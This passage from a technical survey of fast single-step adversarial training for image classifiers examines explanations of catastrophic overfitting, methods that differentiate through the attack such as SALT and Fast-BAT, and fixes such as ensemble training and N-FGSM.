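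FGSM also works well at the start of training because randomly initialised networks are nearly linear at this scale. An untrained ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85. The attack depends on this near-linearity, which networks then lose during training.

Starting the attack from a random point doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. With the step size that Wong and colleagues recommend, a random start raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy still fell to 0% at 10/255. The collapse can also happen later in training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

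Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that the random start helps only because it makes the perturbation shorter, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. For a step of size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}a^3}, \qquad a = \alpha/\varepsilon .$$

At the recommended a = 1.25, the formula gives 0.89ε, or about 7/255 when ε is 8/255. At a = 2 it gives exactly ε, which also accounts for the failed run with a step of 16/255. With early stopping, a network trained using plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD. This was almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start and well above the 36.35% with a full step.

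Perturbation length can't fully explain the collapse, though. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) kept the random start but stopped clipping the result to the budget, which makes perturbations longer. PGD accuracy rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest workable budget rose from 8/255 to 11/255. Results on ImageNet don't fit the length explanation neatly either. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, although they lacked the resources to repeat the runs.

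Andriushchenko and Flammarion's most convincing experiment used a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters. After the network's robustness collapsed, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the other filters. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, so a single learned feature caused most of the non-linearity in this network. They could not find such filters in deep networks, and the experiment does not explain why training makes the filter grow.

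### Distorted loss along the attack direction

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, tested 100 points between an image and its FGSM example. They used only images that the network classified correctly both before and after the full step, and measured the share that it misclassified at one or more of the points between. They call this share distortion.

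In a CIFAR-10 run with random starts and a budget of 8/255, distortion appeared at epoch 22, exactly when accuracy under seven-step PGD collapsed. The distortion disappeared at about epoch 45 and robustness returned, but robustness collapsed again around epoch 72 and never recovered. A network trained on two-step PGD never showed distortion. During the final collapse, the squared length of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier value, and PGD's perturbations got smaller, presumably because a small change was enough to cause an error.

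Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to training only on full-size perturbations, which does nothing to keep the loss low for smaller perturbations in the same direction. Their remedy chose a perturbation size for each image, which made the average perturbation smaller, so they tested whether that reduction explained the benefit. In a new run, they applied the remedy's average size from each epoch to every image, and robustness still collapsed. This is good evidence that the remedy works because it accounts for where each image is vulnerable, rather than because it makes perturbations smaller on average.

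A collapse can also happen without distortion. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary from a linear approximation and moves that far. The network collapsed, but no new boundary formed along the attack direction, and larger perturbations stayed more damaging than smaller ones. Instead, DeepFool's perturbations shrank until they were harmless.

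A steeper loss near the image could make FGSM's fixed step overshoot a narrow peak and make DeepFool, which divides by the slope, stop short. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) also suggests that steepness contributes to the collapse. It sorted training images into groups by the size of their gradients and trained a model on each group. As the step size grew, the models trained on images with large gradients lost their robustness first.

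### Data features that encode the label

None of these measurements explains why the loss surface bends in the first place. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tried to find out by causing the collapse on purpose. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class:

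$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\,v(y),$$

where every entry of v(y) is −1 or +1 and β sets the strength. They then ran FGSM training at 4/255 and 6/255, budgets at which the unmodified data caused no collapse.

When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the pattern and training went normally. When β was much larger, the network could classify images robustly from the pattern alone, because no permitted perturbation could hide it. When β was close to ε, PGD accuracy fell to zero. In that range the pattern is easy to learn and very useful on clean images, but an attacker can disrupt it, so a robust network has to combine it with the content of the image.

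Tests on images with the right pattern, no pattern or the pattern of a different class showed which information the networks used. A PGD-trained network used both the pattern and the image. An FGSM-trained network did the same until about epoch 8, when its robustness collapsed. After that it relied on the pattern alone, as a network with ordinary training does.

The curvature of the loss rose steeply in both kinds of training before epoch 8. It then levelled off under PGD but exploded under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conjecture that a network needs curvature to combine the two sources of information. They supported this by removing from each image everything that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network no longer had to combine anything. Curvature then stayed low, and training did not collapse in any of the settings they had tried before.

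The best available explanation is that gradient descent increases the curvature of the loss surface because doing so lowers the loss on adversarial examples that still work. At some point the surface is too curved for FGSM to find adversarial examples reliably. PGD training corrects the problem, unlike FGSM training, because PGD can find the new adversarial examples that the curvature creates.

It's less clear how much of this carries over to unmodified images. On the original CIFAR-10 data at 8/255, curvature followed the same two phases, and removing fine detail from the images raised the PGD accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%. That fits with the noise-amplifying filter in the four-filter network. But at 16/255, the same treatment left accuracy at 0.0%. The experiments show that features of this kind are enough to cause a collapse, but not that they cause every collapse.

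The results of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues support the claim that the network falls back on easy features once FGSM stops working. The researchers go further than these results when they describe the collapse as a shortcut that lets the network avoid learning complex robust features.

### The perturbation as a backdoor trigger

Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation for the collapse, comparing the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger. If the perturbation contains a pattern that identifies the class, the model can lower its loss on the current adversarial examples by using that pattern. Gradient descent can find this solution with the perturbation held fixed, so the zero derivative doesn't prevent it.

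They propose that a collapsed network has two pathways, one that responds to the image and one that responds to the perturbation. They found that collapsed networks contain weights far from the average for their layer, and suspected that these outliers form the pathway that responds to the perturbation. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, penalising the outliers kept accuracy under ten-step PGD at 36.2%, compared with 0.0% for the unmodified method at the end of training. Ordinary weight decay didn't prevent the collapse.

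The evidence for what triggers the collapse is weaker. Zhao and colleagues relied on their experiment with a penalty that pushed each perturbation away from its class average. The penalty, as printed, depends on the parameters only through the sign of the gradient, so its derivative is zero and it should not affect training. But it consistently prevented the collapse on two datasets and two architectures, so their code presumably replaced the sign with something differentiable. Without knowing what the replacement was, it's hard to say which property of the perturbation the penalty removed.

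Two of their other findings also fit the explanation poorly. Perturbations for images of the same class resembled each other less in FGSM training than in PGD training, where no collapse occurs. They also concede that the triggers contribute only marginally in a variant of FGSM that starts from accumulated past perturbations.

### Pan's measurements of weight drift

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, saving the current weights and their exponential moving average every 100 batches. After each batch, the average keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last 2,000 batches or so.

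Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The table shows what happened over the 100 batches of one collapse.

| Measurement | Current weights, before | Current weights, after | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Measured at checkpoints every 25 batches, robustness to PGD fell over about 75 batches. The training attack had already been weakening, with its cosine similarity to PGD declining from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. This order makes sense if a weak attack leaves the network training on effectively clean images, which would also explain why clean accuracy rose.

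Images became vulnerable at different times during the collapse. Of the validation images that the network had classified robustly, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images for which the network's margin in favor of the correct class had always been smaller. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

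Pan then measured the training loss and the robustness along straight lines between the two sets of weights:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

where w̄ is the average and w the current weights. There were twelve such lines, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and Pan recomputed the FGSM examples at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along all twelve. On the six lines that ended at collapsed weights, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, with the sharpest drop beginning 60% to 80% of the way along. The collapsed weights did not have a lower training loss than the average.

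From this Pan argues that training exerts almost no force against the drift. For a direction v in weight space and a learning rate η, the expected movement along v in one update is

$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla L, v\rangle ,$$

where L is the training loss. If the loss is nearly flat along v, this is close to zero, so updates don't bring the weights back after they have moved. Pan concludes that the noise from random batches then moves them along v, off what amounts to a plateau.

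### No push back, or a pull towards collapse?

Pan claims that there is a degenerate minimum where the attack is weak and the loss is low. This doesn't imply that training moves the weights toward that minimum because the loss is lower there. Pan's measurements count against this stronger claim, since the collapsed weights had no lower training loss than the average.

However, they don't refute it. The lines start from averaged weights, while training moved between sets of current weights. Averaged weights often have a lower loss than current ones, so the collapsed weights could have the same loss as the average and still a lower loss than the weights just before the collapse. In the run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under FGSM doubled within about an epoch, which would be unlikely if the training loss had hardly changed.

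The 7.5% figure may also understate the change. Pan used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads some of the target probability over the wrong classes. In the standard version with ten classes, the lowest possible loss is about 1.44, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of about 2.30. If the loss is 1.8, a change of 7.5% is 0.135, nearly a sixth of the gap between those two values. That is still much smaller than the drop in robustness.

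A more serious objection to the idea that noise drives the drift is Pan's report that, in plain FGSM training, the drift has a persistent bias and eventually pulls the average along with it. Pan also made these measurements in plain FGSM training. A bias means that something consistently pushes the weights in one direction, and even a small push can eventually overtake the noise. Over T batches, random steps of size σ move the weights about σ√T, while a steady push of size b per batch moves them bT. If b is σ/50, the push overtakes the noise after 2,500 batches, or about six and a half epochs with 128 images per batch.

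Training also seems to pull the weights back sometimes. Pan found that in the 3,000 batches before the collapse, the cosine between the two attacks fluctuated more and more, and each value resembled the previous one more closely. Systems often behave this way when the force holding them in a stable state is fading, which suggests that such a force existed earlier in training. The network that Kim and colleagues followed recovered for more than twenty epochs without any change to its training.

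*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) plausibly attributes the recovery to the random start, which it says lets the attack on a collapsed network find damaging perturbations again. In an experiment without the random start, a few batches of PGD training after each collapse were enough for the network to recover every time and remain robust overall. So when a network stays collapsed, it is because the FGSM loss doesn't push its weights back toward robustness. The PGD loss is high at the same weights, and a few batches of its gradients are enough to move them.

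Pan's weaker claim is therefore well supported for plain FGSM training around the time of the collapse. No one has shown that either random noise or a lower training loss moves the weights there.

### Compatible and conflicting explanations

Most of these explanations describe different parts of the same process. Features that are easy to learn but not robust can lead the network to increase curvature. Curvature reduces local linearity, so the FGSM step overshoots the damaging points. FGSM then stops penalising the network for relying on easy features, and the training loss barely changes, so nothing reverses the process. The network could also learn to use class patterns in the perturbation at any stage.

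The experiment with PGD at the corners of the box rules out a lack of variety as the general cause, and the DeepFool experiment rules out distortion along the attack direction. Zhao and colleagues attribute the damage to a small number of outlying weights, while Pan found that the change was spread widely. Restoring the weight tensors that had changed most, up to a fifth of the total, raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The budgets and training methods differed, so both could be right about their own networks.

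The shortcut and drift explanations differ on whether the training loss favours the collapsed weights. One could settle this by averaging the training gradient over many batches just before the collapse and measuring its component along the direction in which the weights then move. A component near zero would support drift through noise, while a consistent push towards the collapsed weights would support the shortcut. Another test would be to train with larger batches, which reduce noise and so should delay a collapse caused by it. Pan's three runs collapsed within three epochs of one another, which looks more like a steady push than a random walk, though their shared learning-rate schedule could also explain the similar timing.

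Distinguishing the trigger explanation from simple overshooting would require a different experiment, such as computing FGSM perturbations on images of cats, adding them to images of dogs, and showing the results to a collapsed network. If the perturbations work as a trigger, the network should often classify the dogs as cats. If FGSM merely steps over the damaging region around each image, the cat perturbations should have no particular tendency to produce that answer.

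## Does it help to differentiate through the attack?

A developer can include the adversary's response in the training gradient by replacing the signed attack with one that has a useful derivative. Several groups have done this, and some of their models are more robust than models trained with single signed steps. But they also changed the attack used in training, and nobody seems to have shown that the improvement came from differentiating through it.

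### The 2014 attempt

Goodfellow and colleagues tried differentiating through the attack in the same paper in which they pointed out that the sign function has zero derivative. One replacement attack rotated the input by a small angle towards the gradient, and another added a scaled copy of the gradient. Both attacks are differentiable, but neither regularised the network nearly as well as FGSM, meaning that neither improved accuracy on ordinary test images as much. They gave no figures, but suggested that these adversarial examples might be easier to resist.

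That is plausible for the scaled gradient, which moves most pixels by less than ε within the same budget. If the 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image followed a normal distribution, the scaled step would raise a linear loss by only about a third as much as FGSM. A weaker attack could easily have hidden any benefit from anticipation. Separating the two effects requires training with the same attack twice, once with the response term and once without it.

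A short calculation shows how closely they are linked. Suppose the attack adds c·g, where g is the input gradient, and the loss is nearly linear around the image. The loss on the adversarial example is then about

$$L(\theta, x, y) + c\,\|g\|_2^2 .$$

For a scaled-gradient attack, the direct term, which holds the perturbation fixed, supplies half of the derivative of $c\|g\|_2^2$, and the response term supplies the other half. Dropping the response term and doubling $c$ would give the same update. With FGSM, the loss is about $L + \varepsilon\|g\|_1$, and the direct term supplies the whole derivative. So as long as the loss stays nearly linear, FGSM training loses nothing when the sign function blocks the response term, and differentiating through a scaled-gradient attack has the same effect as strengthening it. Differentiating through the attack can have a separate effect only where the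 loss is noticeably curved, which is also where a single step becomes unreliable.

### Unrolling the attack

The most general way to differentiate through an attack is unrolling. The software treats the attack's steps as part of the computation, like extra layers of the network, and applies the chain rule to all of them. If step k adds an update $u(\delta^{k-1}, \theta)$ to the perturbation, then

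$$\frac{d\delta^k}{d\theta} = \frac{d\delta^{k-1}}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial u}{\partial \delta^{k-1}}\,\frac{d\delta^{k-1}}{d\theta}.$$

The second term is the effect of the parameters on the step, and the third is their effect on the step's starting point. Both are zero for signed steps, so the attack has to use the gradient's actual values.

Because u contains the input gradient, its derivatives are second derivatives of the loss. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the full matrix dδ/dθ for one CIFAR-10 image would have about 34 billion entries. Training needs only the product of this matrix with a single vector v, the slope of the loss at the finished adversarial example. For small h, the software can approximate the products it needs (Hessian-vector products) from two ordinary gradients:

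$$\nabla_\theta\big(v \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big) \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta+hv, y) - \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta-hv, y)}{2h}.$$

Every unrolled step needs products of this kind, so the computation grows with the number of steps in the attack. It is still far less than the computation needed to change the parameters one at a time and rerun the attack after each change.

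### A leader and a follower

*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies unrolling to language models. It treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which the leader (the model) moves first and allows for the reply of the follower (the attack). The attack perturbs word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on how much the perturbation changes the model's output, and the gradient of that penalty includes the response term.

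Zuo and colleagues said explicitly that they wanted higher accuracy on unaltered text, not robustness. The table compares their method, SALT, with ordinary training and with SMART, an earlier method that uses a similar penalty without the response term. The first four rows are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human one. The last row is the average development-set score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks.

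| Task | Ordinary training | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German to English | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English to German | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| GLUE average | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

SALT beats SMART by 0.5 to 1.3 points, which is the best evidence in any of this work that the response term helps. But the comparison doesn't isolate that term, because SMART also uses a different optimisation method and its GLUE score comes from its original paper rather than a new run alongside SALT.

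The gain may come from the response term moving the parameters to where the perturbation does less harm. Zuo and colleagues gave the model the leader's role because an adversary that is too strong can stop a model from fitting clean data. Less harmful perturbations would explain why SALT reached a lower training loss than SMART on the two GLUE tasks they examined. They would also explain why, when the perturbation limit was raised from 0.01 to 0.5 on German-to-English translation, SMART's score fell steadily while SALT's held up over a wide range.

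How the perturbation became less harmful doesn't affect accuracy on clean text, but it matters for robustness, because the model may have weakened only this attack and left stronger perturbations within the budget. Zuo and colleagues ran one robustness test, on questions that people had written to fool language models, and SALT scored 49.3% on the development set against 47.8% for SMART. But that test has no perturbation budget and no search for the worst perturbation, so it can't detect gradient masking.

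### How Fast-BAT works

Zhang and colleagues did aim at robustness. Their algorithm, Fast-BAT, takes the simplified attack problem that fast adversarial training solves and puts the gradient itself in place of its signs. The penalty on distance from the starting point z remains, with weight λ/2. The solution is a step of size 1/λ against the gradient of the attack objective ℓ_atk, followed by projection:

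$$\delta^* = \Pi\left(z - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\delta \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, z)\right).$$

Projection makes this awkward to differentiate, so Zhang and colleagues start from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the solution of an optimisation problem with constraints. Differentiating them with respect to θ gives two results. A pixel at the edge of its permitted range stays there when the parameters change slightly, so its implicit gradient is zero. A pixel strictly inside its range moves with the gradient:

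$$\frac{\partial \delta_i^*}{\partial \theta} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,m_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big(\nabla_\delta \ell_{\text{atk}}\big)_i ,$$

where the mask mᵢ is 1 for a pixel inside its range and 0 for a pixel at the edge.

This formula leaves out the second derivatives of the attack objective with respect to the input. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that curvature makes single-step attacks fail, but the omission did little harm in practice. Including the second derivatives raised PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 48.83% to 49.13%, and it increased the time per epoch from 61.4 to 82.6 seconds.

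Suppose three pixels have z = 0 and loss gradients of 0.2, 0.03 and −0.01, with a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 2. The raw step is (0.4, 0.06, −0.02), which projection turns into (0.1, 0.06, −0.02). The first pixel is at the edge of the budget and contributes nothing to the implicit gradient, but the other two do. With a step size of 20, all three pixels would reach the edge, giving the same perturbation as FGSM, (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), and an implicit gradient of zero. A longer step therefore makes the attack more like FGSM and leaves fewer pixels that contribute to the implicit gradient.

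The parameter update combines the direct term, with learning rate α₁, and the response term, with learning rate α₂. The chain rule would make the two rates equal, but Zhang and colleagues set α₂ to 0.1λα₁, which is about 0.5% of α₁ for a budget of 8/255 and about 1% for 16/255. Fast-BAT therefore uses only a small fraction of the response that a full derivative would include.

Even that fraction doesn't quite describe the adversary's response. The exact derivative combines the slope at the finished adversarial example with the effect of the parameters on the gradient at z, where the attack measured it. The printed update takes both quantities at the finished example. If the attack objective is the negative of the training loss, the update is then the same as ordinary gradient descent, with δ* fixed, on

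$$L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) + 0.05\sum_i m_i\, g_i^2 ,$$

where gᵢ is the slope of the training loss along pixel i at the adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues stress that Fast-BAT needs no explicit regulariser, but on this reading it contains one, a penalty on steep slopes at pixels inside their permitted range.

Developers can add a slope penalty without any theory of how the adversary will respond. Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalised the absolute slopes of a network's outputs on MNIST. For one network without adversarial training, a stronger penalty raised accuracy under FGSM from 22.6% to 46.0%. Adding the penalty to FGSM training at ε = 0.3 raised accuracy under FGSM from 95.7% to 97.6% for that network but lowered it from 98.7% to 97.8% for another. They argued that if the outputs are flat at both the image and its FGSM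 example, they should be nearly constant in between, but a function can be flat at two points and have a peak between them. FGSM, the only attack they tried, would miss such a peak.

### Fast-BAT's results

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and averaged the results of ten runs. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Every network in the table was trained and tested with the same budget.

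| Training method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% |
| Two-step PGD | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% |
| Fast-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% |
| Seven-step PGD | 81.43% | 47.05% | 61.55% | 22.99% |

At 8/255, Fast-BAT is 3.3 points more accurate than fast adversarial training under AutoAttack, but 2.4 points less accurate on clean images. It takes 61.4 seconds per epoch, compared with 23.1 for fast adversarial training. Seven-step PGD is even more robust, but reaching its best model took 121.5 minutes, compared with 20.5 for Fast-BAT.

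The gain doesn't appear to come from gradient masking. Fast-BAT's accuracy is 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD, the same drop as for fast adversarial training. Perturbations transferred from undefended networks do much less damage than running PGD on the Fast-BAT network directly, leaving accuracy at 78% or higher. Fast-BAT also stayed robust at larger perturbation budgets without early stopping, whereas fast adversarial training collapsed.

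### How much of the gain comes from the response term?

Fast-BAT's default starting point z comes from an earlier unsigned gradient step, so the attack computes the input gradient twice. That makes two-step PGD a fairer comparison than fast adversarial training. At 16/255, two-step PGD closes nearly half of the gap between fast adversarial training and Fast-BAT. At 8/255 it closes none of it, so a second gradient computation can't explain the whole gap. The rest could come from the unsigned steps, the response term or both.

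Zhang and colleagues also tried other starting points at 16/255, keeping the response term in every run.

| Method | Starting point | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-BAT | Unsigned gradient step | 68.16% | 27.69% |
| Fast-BAT | Signed gradient step of ε/2 | 75.30% | 19.42% |
| Fast-BAT | Random point | 43.42% | 21.25% |
| Fast-BAT | Random corner | 62.19% | 16.50% |
| Fast adversarial training | Random point | 44.15% | 21.83% |

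When both methods start from a random point, Fast-BAT does no better than fast adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues report that Fast-BAT then suffers catastrophic overfitting, even though it includes the response term. Changing only the starting point moved PGD accuracy by as much as 11 points, so the quality of the attack matters a great deal.

The test of step size supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues adjusted α₂ with each step size so that the response term kept the same coefficient. As the step size 1/λ rose from 500/255 to 2,500/255, PGD accuracy rose from 19.02% to 27.69%, then fell to 25.32% at 3,500/255. A longer step therefore improved robustness up to a point, even though it pushes more pixels to the edge, where there is no response to anticipate.

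A further test varies α₂, the response weight, but the attack step seems to have changed with it. PGD accuracy was 21.42%, 23.34%, 27.69% and 20.53% as α₂ fell from 2.5% to 0.8% of α₁. The first three figures are identical to results from the step-size test, and the two largest values of α₂ are the ones that the usual rule gives for those step sizes. Zhang and colleagues report no run with α₂ set to zero, which would have isolated the response term.

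Their theoretical argument for the term is also weaker than they suggest. They say in an appendix that the implicit gradient cannot be omitted in general because the perturbation is constrained, even when the attacker maximises the training loss itself. But Danskin's theorem and their own optimality conditions both imply that the response term vanishes at an exact solution, so it matters in Fast-BAT only because the attack is inexact.

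High robustness also doesn't depend on differentiating through the attack. Pan reached 50.45% under AutoAttack at 8/255 with a single signed step, whose implicit gradient is zero. However, that method trains for five times as many epochs and adds its own penalties.

### Rewarding a weak attack

Anticipating an inexact attack can do harm. Consider an input with one coordinate and an attack that moves it by c·g. If s is the slope of the loss at the adversarial example, the response term is

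$$c\,s\,\frac{dg}{d\theta},$$

so gradient descent pushes g in the direction opposite to s. Before the attack reaches a peak in the loss, s and g have the same sign, and the response term makes the loss flatter at the image. If the attack steps over the peak, s and g have opposite signs, and the response term makes the loss steeper at the image. The next attack then takes a longer step and lands further down the far side. The reported loss falls while the peak remains, much as in the one-parameter example, where anticipation widened the gap between the reported and true losses.

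Fast-BAT avoids this reversal because its printed update takes both quantities at the same point, so it always penalises steepness. The risk is that flattening the loss where the attack stopped makes that point look like a maximum even when it isn't one. The AutoAttack results suggest that this did little harm in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Pan describes a related danger with a penalty that doesn't differentiate through the attack. The penalty is the squared difference between a network's outputs on the clean image and on its adversarial version. The attack starts at a random point near the clean image, and one could measure the difference from that point instead. Pan argues that this would reward the network for flattening the direction the attack uses, and reports that it produced a "masking feedback loop" that destroyed robustness.

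The mechanism is plausible, but Pan's appendix doesn't support the result. In it, a run with the penalty tied to the starting point scored 49.85% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 49.92% for a comparable run without that change. Other variants did collapse. One that used averaged weights as its reference reached 94% accuracy on its training attack by epoch 8, and three runs with heavier penalties ended between 5% and 8% under AutoAttack. Pan may have been referring to one of these, or the loop may appear only with a heavy penalty. The published result is a reason for caution about penalties that depend on the attack, but it doesn't show that this one causes masking.

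### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has made the response easier to compute but has not established that computing it helps. Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, deal with the points where an attack like Fast-BAT's has no derivative. In the three-pixel example, a pixel moves by twice its gradient, up to a limit of 0.1, so the derivative drops from 2 to 0 when the gradient passes 0.05. This kink is milder than the jump in FGSM's perturbation, but it can still cause problems for algorithms that assume a smooth objective.

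To solve this, they add a small random linear term to the attack objective and average over its possible values. Any given parameter setting then has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink, and the averaged objective is differentiable. They prove that training converges in a suitable sense if the attack objective is strongly convex. A neural network's loss does not meet this condition unless the developer adds a term like Fast-BAT's distance penalty. In their adversarial training experiments, the algorithm did better than existing two-level methods and was competitive with popular adversarial training methods. The methods compared differ in more than the response term, so these experiments don't isolate its effect.

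Qiu and colleagues, who estimate the response by changing one parameter at a time, also report competitive results on adversarial training. Unlike their baselines, their method has no access to the attack's objective, so the experiment tests whether a developer can do without that access, not whether including the response works better than leaving it out.

Wang and colleagues present their method as two-level optimisation, which can be misleading because it doesn't differentiate through the attack. It mixes adversarial examples from the previous epoch with new ones, and gives the old ones more weight when the network classifies the new ones confidently. Other current methods openly avoid differentiating through the attack. *ExGrad* (2026), for example, computes its adversarial examples with PGD and then treats them as constants, as Mądry and colleagues did in 2017.

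No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to switch the response term on and off while holding the attack fixed. Fast-BAT would make this experiment easy because α₂ is already a separate setting. One could fix the step size and starting point, train with α₂ at zero, at its usual value and at the full value given by the chain rule, and measure each network's robustness with AutoAttack. Comparing each network's loss under the training attack with its loss under a long PGD attack would show whether the response term had lowered the worst-case loss or only weakened the training attack.

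## Can single-step adversarial training be made trustworthy?

On small images, the best single-step methods now produce networks about as robust as those from multi-step training, and they take between a third and a little over half of the training time. Several of these methods still collapse when the dataset or the budget changes. The collapse doesn't show in the training loss, so a developer has to check the network with a stronger attack.

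Some repairs change which network generates the perturbations, where the attack starts or how far it moves. Others penalise curvature in the loss, or reset the weights when robustness drops. Hardly any restore the derivative that the sign function removes from gradient descent.

The repairs are hard to compare because researchers have used different networks, training schedules and attacks. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, therefore reimplemented 19 fast methods and two versions of PGD training and ran all 21 under one protocol. For CIFAR-10, they used each method to train a ResNet-18 three times, for 100 epochs each time with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

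### Attacks computed on other networks

Tramèr and colleagues introduced ensemble adversarial training to reduce the network's influence over its own training attack. They randomly alternated between single-step perturbations computed on a few pretrained networks and those computed on the network in training.

The network being trained can't weaken the perturbations from the fixed networks, because these perturbations don't depend on its parameters. Their derivative with respect to those parameters is zero, so the gradient used in training omits no term on these batches. However, a perturbation computed on another network is rarely the worst one for the network being trained.

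Tramèr and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet this way and attacked it with 20 transfer attacks, computed on networks not used in training. The strongest attack produced an error rate of 40.8% after ordinary single-step training, 34.0% after training with two fixed networks, and 33.4% with three. The error rate on clean images rose from 22.0% to 23.6% with two networks and 24.2% with three. Training also took 280 epochs instead of 187, partly because the batches were smaller.

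Ensemble training made gradient masking less severe. With two fixed networks, the single-step attack reached 13% of the best loss found, and with three it reached 18%, compared with 7% after ordinary single-step training and 19% for a standard network. But the networks were no more robust to white-box attacks, since multi-step attacks and single-step attacks with a random start caused about as many errors as before.

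The protection against transfer attacks didn't last either. An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, and it kept 73.0% accuracy against the strongest of the original transfer attacks. In a note from April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that the best transfer attack by then cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%, using perturbations of up to 16/255. Their theoretical guarantee had covered only future attacks not much stronger than those used in training. They added that other researchers had since made multi-step training work on ImageNet, with results that superseded their own.

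### Random noise

Starting the attack from a random point is the simplest repair, since it needs no extra gradient computation, but its success depends heavily on the details. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on their own random-start attack. The network classified over 90% of digits correctly under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues had more success with fast adversarial training, which clips the perturbation to the budget after the step. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46.06% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255 after 12 minutes of training.

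Wong and colleagues described random-start FGSM training as equal to PGD training. Its result matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published for PGD training, but seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% in 69 minutes when Wong and colleagues ran it on their own faster schedule. In that like-for-like comparison, random-start FGSM scored 4.6 points lower and took about a sixth of the time.

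A budget of 8/255 is also close to the limit for this method on CIFAR-10, since it collapsed at 10/255 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests. In the benchmark, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 averaged 43.09% across three runs, but with a standard deviation of 5.33 points.

Stopping training before the collapse preserves some robustness, but less than PGD training achieves, and it lowers clean accuracy. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests at 16/255, random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD attack, while ten-step PGD training reached 30.65%. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training early, the network classified 71.14% of clean images correctly, compared with 85.18% for the network that trained to the end and collapsed.

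de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got much further by adding more noise and leaving out the clipping. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as a change to the training image and not as part of the attack:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big),$$

where each entry of η is a random number between −k and k. The usual settings are k = 2ε and α = ε, so a training image can differ from the original by up to 3ε in any pixel. Testing still uses the ordinary budget.

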